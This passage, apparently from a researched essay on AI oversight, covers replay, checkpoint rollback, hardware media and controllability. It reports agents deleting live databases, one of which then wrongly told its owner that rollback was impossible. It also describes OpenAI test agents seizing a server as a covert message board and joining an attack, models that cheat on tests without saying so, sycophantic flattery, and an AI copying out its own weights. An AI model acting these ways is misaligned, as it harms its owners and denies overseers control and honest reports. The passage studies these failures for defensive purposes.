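Varied replay might have settled some questions that reading left open. For example, researchers could have restarted agents just before they joined the attack, to see how often they would join again and whether a clearer instruction would stop them. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model responsible for about 95 percent of the activity, and neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could use it. Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is understandable, but a developer could still keep a copy for investigators to run in strict isolation, with simulated tools.

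People who study a replay at leisure may also misjudge what they see. In 2016, the psychologists Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse reported that viewers judged violent acts to be more intentional when they watched them in slow motion. The person in the film seemed to have more time to think. Playback speed can also affect judgments about causes. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* describes a classic demonstration by the psychologist Albert Michotte, in which one object moves up to another and the second starts to move. Viewers see the first object launch the second at normal speed, but they see two separate movements when the objects move much more slowly.

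These experiments were about human acts and moving objects on film, so they don't show that people misread AI logs in the same way. But the situations are similar enough for some caution. An investigator may spend a day reading commands that an agent issued within ten seconds, and that slow pace could make a hasty sequence look like a careful plan. The original timing would help her correct for this. METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct them.

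## What can restoring a checkpoint undo?

To restore a folder that an agent deleted, somebody has to return to a checkpoint, a state the operator saved earlier, and discard what happened after it. This rollback gives supervisors a second chance when they were too slow to prevent a harm. A replay may show why the agent deleted the folder, but it won't bring the folder back.

An operator can restore the model's weights, the agent's memory (its conversation so far and any notes it keeps between runs), or the files and machines it works on. Restoring one of these does not change the other two, and even restoring all three does not remove an email the agent has already sent to a stranger.

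### What it takes to save each part

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. The weights don't change while people use the model, so one copy covers every run. During training they change constantly, and a checkpoint must also include the running averages that the training program uses to compute its next adjustments. In a common setup, each checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per weight, or 840 gigabytes. Storing a hundred of them, or 84 terabytes, costs about $1,700 a month at $20 per terabyte, which is very little compared with the cost of training the model.

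An agent's memory is tiny by comparison. A conversation of 100,000 tokens is about 400 kilobytes of text.

The storage needed to save files and machines depends mostly on the method. Suppose an agent works on a virtual computer with a 50-gigabyte disk and issues 40 commands. Saving a full copy before each command would take 2,000 gigabytes. If each command changes 5 megabytes and the operator saves only the changes, the disk and the saved changes together take 50.2 gigabytes.

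A faster agent does more between two checkpoints. If the operator saves the machine every hour and the agent issues 100 commands an hour, a rollback discards the work of up to 100 commands. At ten times the speed, it discards up to 1,000. Saving after every 100 commands would keep the maximum at 100, but the faster agent would then need ten checkpoints an hour instead of one. Both schedules require hardware whose state the operator can copy exactly.

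Restoring only one part can leave it at odds with the others. The file-tidying agent could run into trouble in these ways:

| What the operator restores | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Only the files | The agent's conversation still lists the contracts as moved, so it looks for them in a folder that no longer exists |
| Only the memory | The agent starts again on a half-tidied drive and may take its own new folder for a duplicate |
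| Only the weights | The earlier version of the model finds notes that the withdrawn version wrote, and follows them |

Restoring everything at once avoids these mismatches. Replit, which sells a coding agent, offers a rollback that covers edits, database changes and the conversation with the AI, according to documentation quoted by The Stack. However, an agent that no longer remembers its mistake may repeat it. On a shared drive, a full rollback also erases colleagues' work since the checkpoint.

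### An edit, an email and a payment

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay a $480 invoice from a printing firm. The operator saves a checkpoint at 10:00. At 10:01 the agent misreads the amount and enters a $4,800 payment in the accounts spreadsheet. At 10:02 it emails the firm to say it is sending $4,800, and at 10:03 it sends the money. An accountant notices the error at 10:30 and restores the checkpoint.

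| Action | After the rollback | What the accountant still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet edit | The 10:00 version is back | Enter the payment again, because it did happen |
| Email | The printer still has it | Send a correction |
| Payment | The printer still has the money | Ask for a refund |

The rollback has restored the spreadsheet perfectly and made it wrong. It now shows no payment, while the bank's records show one of $4,800.

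A refund is a compensating action, which offsets an effect without erasing it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) includes such actions in its definition of rollback. The system returns the agent to a checkpoint and carries out a compensating action, where one exists, for every outside effect since that checkpoint. The idea comes from databases, where programmers split a long transaction into steps and pair each step with another that reverses it.

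Tallam would have companies decide in advance which actions they can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and require explicit permission for the last group. The payment probably belongs in the middle group, since the refund depends on the printer's cooperation and the bank may keep a fee. Nobody can unsend the email, and while a correction is good enough for a wrong amount, it would be useless if the email had contained another customer's bank details. Requiring permission gives someone a chance to stop an action like that before it happens.

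The architecture has one component that makes decisions and four that enforce them, in a company's networks, identity systems, devices and data. Tallam built and tested only the core of the decision-making component, so the rollback is still just a specification. Tallam says rollback requires more of the surrounding software than any other intervention in the design. It is especially hard when several agents work at once, because reversing one agent's change may disrupt something another agent has since built on it.

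Few researchers have studied rollback. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 66 with forgetting it, but only 27 had any rollback mechanism. Even that count overstates the work on any one kind of rollback, because it combines correcting a stored fact, reversing a half-finished task and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think the last is rarer still. Their survey covers research more than commercial products, some of which offer rollback.

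Deleting an incorrect stored fact also may not remove the error, because the agent may have copied it into a summary and a saved procedure before anybody found it.

### Paying twice

After the rollback, the agent resumes at 10:00 with a conversation that contains no record of the payment, so it will pay invoice 311 again. If it gets the amount right this time and the refund never arrives, the printer will have received $5,280 in total.

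Payment services protect against repeated requests. The customer's software attaches a label to each payment, and if a second request arrives with the same label, the service doesn't pay again. This works well when ordinary software loses its connection and resends exactly the same request. But a language model may word its request differently the second time. If the customer's software computes the label from the request's wording, "Invoice 311" and "Inv. 311, flyers" produce different labels, and the service pays twice.

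The label is safer if it is based on something the model doesn't write, such as the invoice number in the company's accounts, and stored where a rollback can't remove it. In Tallam's design, the system saves such a label with a checkpoint just before each outside action. This creates a smaller problem, because the correct $480 payment is for the same invoice and now looks like a repeat. Someone has to confirm the refund and issue a new label.

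### Choosing a checkpoint

The newest checkpoint can be the wrong one to restore. Suppose an agent is editing a contract, and version A passes a required check. The agent then saves an experimental version B, which fails the check. If a tool then breaks down, software that restores the latest saved state will resume from B.

*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compared two rules for choosing which checkpoint to restore in situations like this. In all 24 tests, four scripted and 20 with documents written by a model, restoring the newest checkpoint selected the rejected version, while a rule that took the earlier check into account selected the approved one. Under both rules, every run still finished and every final document passed, because later steps repaired the rejected version.

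The choice of starting point can matter even when the final document passes its check, because the check covers only what its programmer thought of. In the 20 document tests, the check looked for an exact piece of text, such as a heading or a citation. If version B had also contained a wrong delivery date, the repaired document could have passed with the date still wrong. Because Zhang and Liu designed all 24 tests so that the newest version was a rejected one, their results don't show how often that happens in practice.

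They also measured how many actions a checkpoint saves. When an eight-step task failed at the last step, completing it took 16 actions in total by starting over and nine by restoring a checkpoint from just before the failure.

Sometimes the agent shouldn't resume from any checkpoint. For example, the connection might fail just after the agent sends a payment, so nobody knows whether the money left. Zhang and Liu tested a controller on cases where an outside effect was unresolved, where all earlier approvals had expired, or where it was fine to continue. In 36 runs, it continued in the 12 where it should have and stopped in the other 24. But the researchers had given the controller the rules and facts it needed. In a real company, the hard part may be finding out that a payment is unresolved.

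Zhang and Liu also log attempted actions and keep the log outside the state that a rollback restores. After a rollback, a supervisor can see that the agent has already tried to pay, even though the agent's memory no longer includes the attempt.

### How many actions are irreversible?

Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that only 0.8 percent of agent actions appear irreversible, which suggests that rollback is widely useful, but a long run can still include an irreversible action. If these actions were spread evenly, a run of 200 actions would have an 80 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992²⁰⁰). They are probably concentrated in certain jobs. Anthropic sampled individual actions, so agents that make long series of small file edits carry more weight in the estimate, and almost half of the actions were in software engineering. An agent that writes to customers all day would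 have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

How an agent deletes data can also affect whether the deletion can be undone. In April 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It was supposed to be working in a test environment, but when its credentials didn't match, it deleted a storage volume that turned out to contain the company's live database. This took about nine seconds, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The backups stored with the volume seemed to be gone too.

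PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, described 30 hours of disruption. Once he reached the chief executive of Railway, which hosted the database, Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Railway's explanation, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that it keeps disaster backups at another site and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older route that deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route.

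No person could have stopped the agent within nine seconds. In the timing condition, the new delay raises *h*, the time before the harm becomes final, from seconds to two days without slowing the agent.

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. It then told him that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, and thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the options. After a failure, an owner should check with the hosting company what can be recovered rather than rely on the agent's answer. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones and improving its rollback.

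Recovery isn't always complete. In a July 2026 incident listed in the AI Incident Database, a tool needed the address of a disposable database, but an agent gave it the address of a developer's live one, and the tool deleted all 22 tables. The developer had granted the agent access, and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

These three outcomes may be better than average, since owners who lose everything don't always publicize it. The PocketOS case still shows the value of keeping a backup where the agent's credentials can't reach it. But an owner who restores last night's copy loses whatever customers have entered since.

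### Withdrawing a model

Developers can roll back a model too. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI recognized the problem by Sunday, April 27, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

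Restoring the weights changed the answers people got from then on, but it didn't help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

Restoring the old weights also didn't remove the cause of the behavior. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined to produce it. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Training the next update with the same mix of rewards might well have produced the same result. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised changes to training as well as the rollback.

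Checkpoints saved during training can help a developer find out when a behavior began. Suppose there are 64 checkpoints and the last one cheats on tests. The developer checks the 32nd. If it cheats, the behavior began there or earlier, so the developer checks the 16th next. Otherwise, the developer checks the 48th. Six checks identify the first checkpoint that cheats, provided the behavior never disappears once it has started.

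Often a behavior has no clear starting point. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that unauthorized communication between agents became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July 2026 attack. A checkpoint from early in such a rise may already have the tendency but show it too rarely for a test to detect. Restoring an even earlier checkpoint is safer but discards more training.

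A rollback removes a learned behavior only if the checkpoint is older than the behavior. Even then, training again under the same conditions may bring it back. OpenAI believes its agents' unauthorized communication grew out of training in which they were allowed to work together. A developer who restored a model from before that training and then repeated the training would risk the same behavior.

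### A rebuilt server

When a company restores a machine but changes little else, the same problem can return, as it did after OpenAI responded to the first signs of trouble in July 2026. Agents in its hacking tests had taken over an internal server and were using it as a message board. On July 5, staff took the server offline and kept a copy of its storage, which was sensible because a rebuild can destroy evidence. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they knew about and rebuilt the server, which cleared the message board as a side effect. The tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had built another message board.

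The staff had removed only some of the causes. They restored the machine but did not change the model. OpenAI notes that it had trained these agents while the first board existed, so they may have learned to look for one. The agents also still had a reason to seek help. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident were among those 198.

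It is hard to say which of these mattered more. Agents created the first board in May with no earlier one to learn from, so the impossible tasks and a shared server might have been enough on their own. OpenAI has since worked on both causes. It isolates its test environments more strictly, trains agents to distrust unauthorized instructions, and rewards them for stopping safely when a task can't be done.

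### Noticing while a clean copy exists

A rollback is possible only if somebody notices the fault before the last clean checkpoint is gone. OpenAI could easily roll back its GPT-4o update because users complained within days and the company still had the previous version. Before release, however, the automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy.

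The message board took much longer to prompt a full investigation. An agent left the first note on May 12, and a team at OpenAI saw some of the activity later that month. The alert that led to the investigation came on July 19, 68 days after the first note. By then, a company that deleted its checkpoints after 60 days would have had none from before that note.

A company could limit the cost of older copies by keeping daily checkpoints for a month and monthly ones for a year, about 42 copies instead of 365. At 840 gigabytes each, they would cost around $700 a month to store. But if the fault is more than a month old, the newest clean copy may be up to a month older than the fault, and restoring that copy discards all the good work done since it was made.

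## Does the physical medium matter?

A company can keep 42 checkpoints of a model because copying a digital file is cheap and exact. Other physical media, such as living neurons, may not allow exact copies.

Overseers depend on being able to do six things with a medium. They pause it to make time for a decision. They read its state, ideally without disturbing it, to monitor a run or study the activations. They copy the state as a checkpoint or as evidence, and reset the medium for a rollback or a fresh test. They repeat a run exactly to check a record of it. They also alter the state to correct a fault or test an explanation, as researchers did when they replaced a model's Texas features with California ones.

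This table shows what an operator can do with full access to the equipment, except in the last row, where engineers have deliberately locked the operator out.

| Medium | Pause | Read without disturbing | Copy | Reset | Repeat identically | Alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks with pencil and paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from slips | Yes |
| Ordinary digital chip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, sometimes at a cost in speed | Yes |
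| Digital chip with built-in weights | Yes | Where the design allows it | Yes | Yes | Yes, in principle | Only in part |
| Analogue chip that learns on its own components | Depends on the design | Approximately | No | Approximately | No | Yes, by more training |
| Living neurons | No | Only a small part | No | No | No | Only by stimulating them |
| Quantum computer | Briefly | Generally no | Not an unknown state | Yes, by starting over | Only on average | Yes, between runs |
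| Digital chip sealed from its operator | Yes | No | Only in encrypted form | Yes | Not without the user's data | Yes, but users can tell |

### A model on paper

Suppose clerks compute a model with 70 billion weights by hand. Each weight takes a multiplication and an addition, so a token needs about 140 billion operations. At ten seconds per operation, one clerk working without breaks would need about 44,000 years per token. A million clerks who divided the work perfectly would need 16 days per token, and more than five months for a ten-token command to delete a folder. However many clerks there were, a token would take at least 19 hours if 6,880 operations had to be done one after another, as in the earlier example of an 80-layer model.

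Access, one of the four conditions of oversight, stays about the same when a computation is run on paper. Every intermediate number is on a sheet of paper, but the operator of a digital chip can save the same numbers.

Understanding does not improve automatically either, because multiplying 0.31 by −1.7 teaches a clerk nothing about folders. But a supervisor has more time to work out what the numbers mean. Researchers need an hour or two to explain one token, which is well within the 19 hours available.

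Time improves enormously but, as with any slowdown, only if the harm depends on tokens the model has yet to produce.

Having clerks do the computation by hand barely changes how the supervisor can intervene. She can tell them to put down their pencils, just as an operator can end a program. But a million people can now make mistakes, and if each gets one operation in 10,000 wrong, every token will contain about 14 million errors.

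Paper has the same six properties as a digital chip, so moving a model from chip to paper affects oversight in much the same way as slowing it down. The other media in the table differ from a chip in these properties.

### Ordinary digital chips

Digital chips store every value as bits, which circuits can read and copy without changing them. But saving every activation from a model that passes on 655,360 of them per token, at two bytes each and 100 tokens a second, would take about 11 terabytes of storage a day. Operators therefore do better to examine activations as the model computes them and save only a few.

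### Weights built into the chip

An ordinary chip spends much of its time and energy moving weights from memory to the circuits that multiply them. Taalas, a Canadian company, builds the weights into the circuits instead. Its HC1 chip contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and generates almost 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, according to company figures reported in heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. Keeping up with that output would take about 3,200 people reading at once. A run of 10,000 tokens would take 0.6 seconds, excluding any time waiting for tools, so only an automatic check could interrupt it.

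A finished Taalas chip can run only the model it was designed for, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026). To support a new model, Taalas changes two of the chip's more than 100 layers and estimates a turnaround of about two months. The operator then has to install the new chips. By comparison, OpenAI took about a day to replace its sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

Some corrections are possible without a new chip, because the HC1 supports low-rank adapters, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026). Normally, part of a layer multiplies its input *x* by a grid of weights *W*. With an adapter, it computes

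*y* = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

where *A* and *B* are much smaller grids that the operator can change. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter of a typical size adds 131,072, less than 1 percent as many. An operator could train one to make the model less sycophantic, but the original weights stay in the chip, and the old behavior returns if somebody switches the adapter off.

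Fixed weights also have advantages for oversight. Neither an intruder nor the model itself can overwrite them, so apart from the adapter, the chip runs the same model that passed the safety tests. Overseers can also study a copy on an ordinary computer, provided they use the same rounded weights. Taalas stores some weights with 3 bits and others with 6, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), so the model Meta published differs slightly from the one on the chip.

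The HC1 is a technology demonstrator, and the model in it dates from July 2024. A second chip is meant for models of about 20 billion weights. In August 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulators' approval, and plans to use Taalas's chips alongside its existing ones. The long lead time matters less for a model that a company wants to run unchanged for years than for one it expects to correct every few weeks.

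### Analogue hardware and mortal computation

An analogue chip can represent a weight by how easily a component conducts electricity (*G*) and an input by a voltage (*V*). The current through the component is then their product, and currents that meet on one wire add up:

*I* = *G*₁*V*₁ + *G*₂*V*₂ + …

Analog computing takes little energy, but no two analog components are exactly alike. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested letting each device learn to use its own components, whatever their flaws. He called this "mortal computation" because what the device has learned is lost when the device fails.

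A small example shows why copying the settings doesn't help. Suppose a device should give one input a weight of 2 and another a weight of 3. Its first component delivers only 90 percent of its setting and its second delivers 110 percent, so training produces settings of 2.22 and 2.73. If an engineer copies these settings to a second device with the opposite flaws, they produce weights of 2.44 and 2.46, and the device treats the two inputs as almost equally important.

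Hinton's alternative is distillation, in which a new device learns to imitate the old one's outputs. The two devices may agree on every tested input but differ on others. If the old device has a rare and dangerous habit, the new one may not have learned it, so a clean result from the new device is weak evidence about the old one. Losing the old device would also leave accident investigators without their best evidence. On the other hand, thieves could not simply download such a system, and it could not spread by copying itself.

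Analogue chips for neural networks already exist. Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM described one with 35 million memory components in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023). But they had trained its networks on ordinary computers, so a digital master copy remained. Mortal computation on the scale of a language model is still a proposal.

Other designs use randomness. *Z1T* (2026), by the American chip company Extropic, explains how the company's recently announced Z1 chip could run part of a language model's computation by averaging many random samples. If a circuit gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average of 100 samples typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.05, and the average of 10,000 samples by about 0.005. Two runs would therefore rarely agree to the last digit, and an investigator would need recorded outputs to reconstruct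 a run.

### Living neurons

The CL1, a computer made by the Australian company Cortical Labs, contains about 800,000 human neurons grown from stem cells. A program sends them small electric pulses through a plate of electrodes and records their signals. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) report that users can work with 60 of the 64 electrodes, about one for every 13,000 neurons. They used one culture to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with 95.6 percent accuracy in the best session. With four kinds of symbol, accuracy fell to 50.6 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent.

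The medium changed during the experiments. The signals at some electrodes drifted, and the best session with those electrodes reached 83.3 percent accuracy, compared with 87.6 percent for a similar layout that avoided them. In later experiments, the culture's activity became concentrated in one small region, and accuracy fell even after the researchers adjusted the setup. The culture's best session would therefore have been a poor basis for approving its later use.

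Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, describe the same difficulty on a larger scale. The researchers, from Cortical Labs and Honda, had 26 cultures of neurons steer toward food in a simulated grid. They could restart the grid from the same random seed but could not return the neurons to the same starting state. Trials were two minutes apart, and the researchers could not rule out that earlier stimulation still had an effect. Because cultures respond differently, the researchers ran the same settings on several at once and combined the scores.

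An operator can stop the pulses, but the cells stay active and may keep adapting without input. The experiments also run only as fast as the cells do, so the team needed about 4,000 hours of real time to try some 1,300 settings. With a digital model, they could have run a thousand identical copies at once and finished in four hours. No one can set the strength of a particular connection to a chosen value, either. In both studies, the researchers sent one pattern of pulses after a success and another after a failure, and relied on the cells to adapt.

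Overseers still have good access to what the culture does in the outside world, because an ordinary program turns the neurons' signals into actions. If a culture steered a robot, a gate could hold each command before it reached the motors. Operators can also check a culture before each session. *CP²N²* (2026) describes control software that verifies a culture's identity, health, calibration and recovery time, and rejects or reschedules the session if a check fails. Its developers have tested it only in simulation.

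Small installations were running in 2026. Cortical Labs has 120 CL1 units in Melbourne, according to Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells*, and a rack of 20 has started up in Singapore. In October the company announced that it had linked 15 units into one system, which improved their performance on learning tasks, according to Thompson's *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (2026). In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the cultures scored 18 to 25 percent higher than a standard learning program given the same number of steps. But the technology is years or decades away from competing with ordinary chips, according to Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026). For now, the systems' limited abilities make it acceptable that overseers know so little about the cells.

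### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. A qubit can be in state 0, state 1, or a combination of the two, which we can describe in simplified form by two numbers, *a* and *b*. Someone who measures the qubit sees 0 with probability *a*² and 1 with probability *b*². The measurement erases *a* and *b* and leaves the qubit in whichever state they saw.

The no-cloning theorem, which William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published in 1982 and Dennis Dieks proved independently, prevents an overseer from copying a qubit in an unknown state and measuring only the copy. Suppose a machine correctly turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum operations act on each part of a combination separately, so the machine turns an equal combination of 0 and 1 into an equal combination of 00 and 11. Measuring those two qubits always gives matching results, but the results from two genuine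 copies would be independent and match only half the time. The machine therefore fails to copy the combination.

The theorem doesn't prevent people from starting over. Someone who knows how to prepare a state can prepare it as often as they like, and the program itself is ordinary text that anyone can copy and read. Programmers use several methods to check quantum programs:

- For some problems, they can verify the answer directly. If the computer has split a large number into factors, an ordinary computer can multiply them.
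- They can simulate small versions of the program on an ordinary computer and compare the results.
- They can stop the program halfway, measure the qubits, and repeat this many times. A thousand runs give the probability of a result to within about three percentage points.
- They can run a series of steps and then the same steps in reverse, which should return the qubits to where they began.

Some measurements do no damage because they reveal little. Error correction relies on measuring whether two qubits agree without revealing the value of either. Urmila Mahadev showed in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (2018) that someone with only an ordinary computer can check a quantum computer's work through a series of challenges, assuming that a certain cryptographic problem is too hard for quantum computers.

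None of these methods lets a monitor watch the full state of a single run, as a linear probe can with a language model. Large language models don't run on the quantum computers that exist in 2026, but an agent could use one as a tool. The agent's requests and the results would be digital, so a monitor could read them and a gate could hold them.

### Chips that their operator cannot read

To protect users, engineers sometimes make ordinary chips unreadable to the operator. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's description, *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), the phone encrypts the request so that only servers running publicly listed software can decrypt it. The server computes an answer, then deletes the data. It has no general-purpose logging and no remote login that would let Apple's staff look inside. Outside researchers can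 inspect the software.

In confidential computing, the hardware prevents its owner from accessing a running program and signs a fingerprint of the software so that users can check what is running. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured a performance overhead below 7 percent for most typical language-model requests, and almost none for larger models and longer texts.

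Homomorphic encryption goes further, because the server never decrypts the data. As a toy example, two employees want to know their combined salary without revealing either one. The first earns $50,000 and adds a secret number, 7,000. The second earns $60,000 and adds 9,000. A server adds the results, 57,000 and 69,000, and returns 126,000, and the employees subtract their 16,000 to get $110,000. Real schemes also support multiplication, which is enough to run a neural network, but they are extremely slow. *THOR* (Moon and colleagues, 2024) needed ten minutes on one chip to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a model with only 110 million weights. A chip of that kind needs a few milliseconds without encryption, so the encrypted version is roughly 100,000 times slower.

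The operator is usually also the overseer. A company that can't read its customers' conversations can't leak them, but it also can't notice when a customer is using an agent to break into a hospital. If the server deletes everything afterward, nobody can read the transcripts the way METR did after the Hugging Face attack.

A monitor can run inside the sealed system and report only whether it found something. This preserves most of the privacy, but people can't check an alert without reading the conversation that triggered it. If a reviewer read every flagged conversation, the 10,000 false alerts a day in the earlier example would each expose an innocent one. The operator could instead let the monitor block a run without showing it to anyone, and the customer could appeal. With homomorphic encryption, even the monitor's result is encrypted with the customer's key, and a customer who is planning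 a crime has no reason to decrypt it for the operator.

Sealed hardware can also help a regulator verify that a company runs the monitor it promised. The regulator could check the signed fingerprint without seeing any customer's data. Even when an agent runs on sealed hardware, the owners of any outside tools it works through still see how it uses those tools.

### Is digital AI easier to oversee than people?

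In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that people have far better tools for controlling digital AI than for controlling one another. Developers can read every weight and activation. They can also calculate how to adjust each weight to get the behavior they want, while parents and teachers can only influence a child's brain from outside. Developers can also reset an AI's memory after every experiment, which makes the results reproducible and prevents the AI from adapting to the tests.

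Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, accepts that people can read and adjust a language model's weights and can't do the same with a brain. But he points out that if a model writes "apple" and somebody asks why it didn't write "banana", a satisfying answer might take decades of work. Nate Soares, in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, similarly describes a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what happens in them.

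"Decades" now looks too pessimistic, since Anthropic's researchers could explain some single tokens within an hour or two. Belrose and Pope's argument also depends less on understanding than this objection suggests, because developers can adjust weights without knowing what any of them does. But developers still need to recognize the behavior they want to remove. Precise control over the weights didn't help OpenAI once its agent had learned to cheat without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

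Byrnes's other objection concerns systems that keep learning while they run, as brains do. If such an AI reads the morning newspaper, its weights change, so yesterday's experiments were done on a slightly different system. This seriously limits what tests can show, but digital systems still have an advantage. Developers could save the weights before the AI reads the newspaper, then restore them and repeat the experiment with a different newspaper, which nobody can do with a culture of neurons. The difficulty would be the number of systems to test. If a thousand copies of a 70-billion-weight model each learned from a different customer, they would become a thousand different models, and saving all of them once would take 140 terabytes. Developers could afford that storage, but perhaps not thorough testing of every model.

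A reset also affects only the parts of a system that the developer restores. In OpenAI's hacking tests, for example, clearing an agent's memory would not have removed the notes on the message board. Modern models can often recognize a test from its content even if they don't remember an earlier one.

Easy copying can also make oversight harder. A thief who takes a model's weights, or an AI that sends its own weights to another server, creates a copy that the original developer can't pause, read or reset. People and cultures of neurons can escape supervision too, but they can't leave behind an identical copy.
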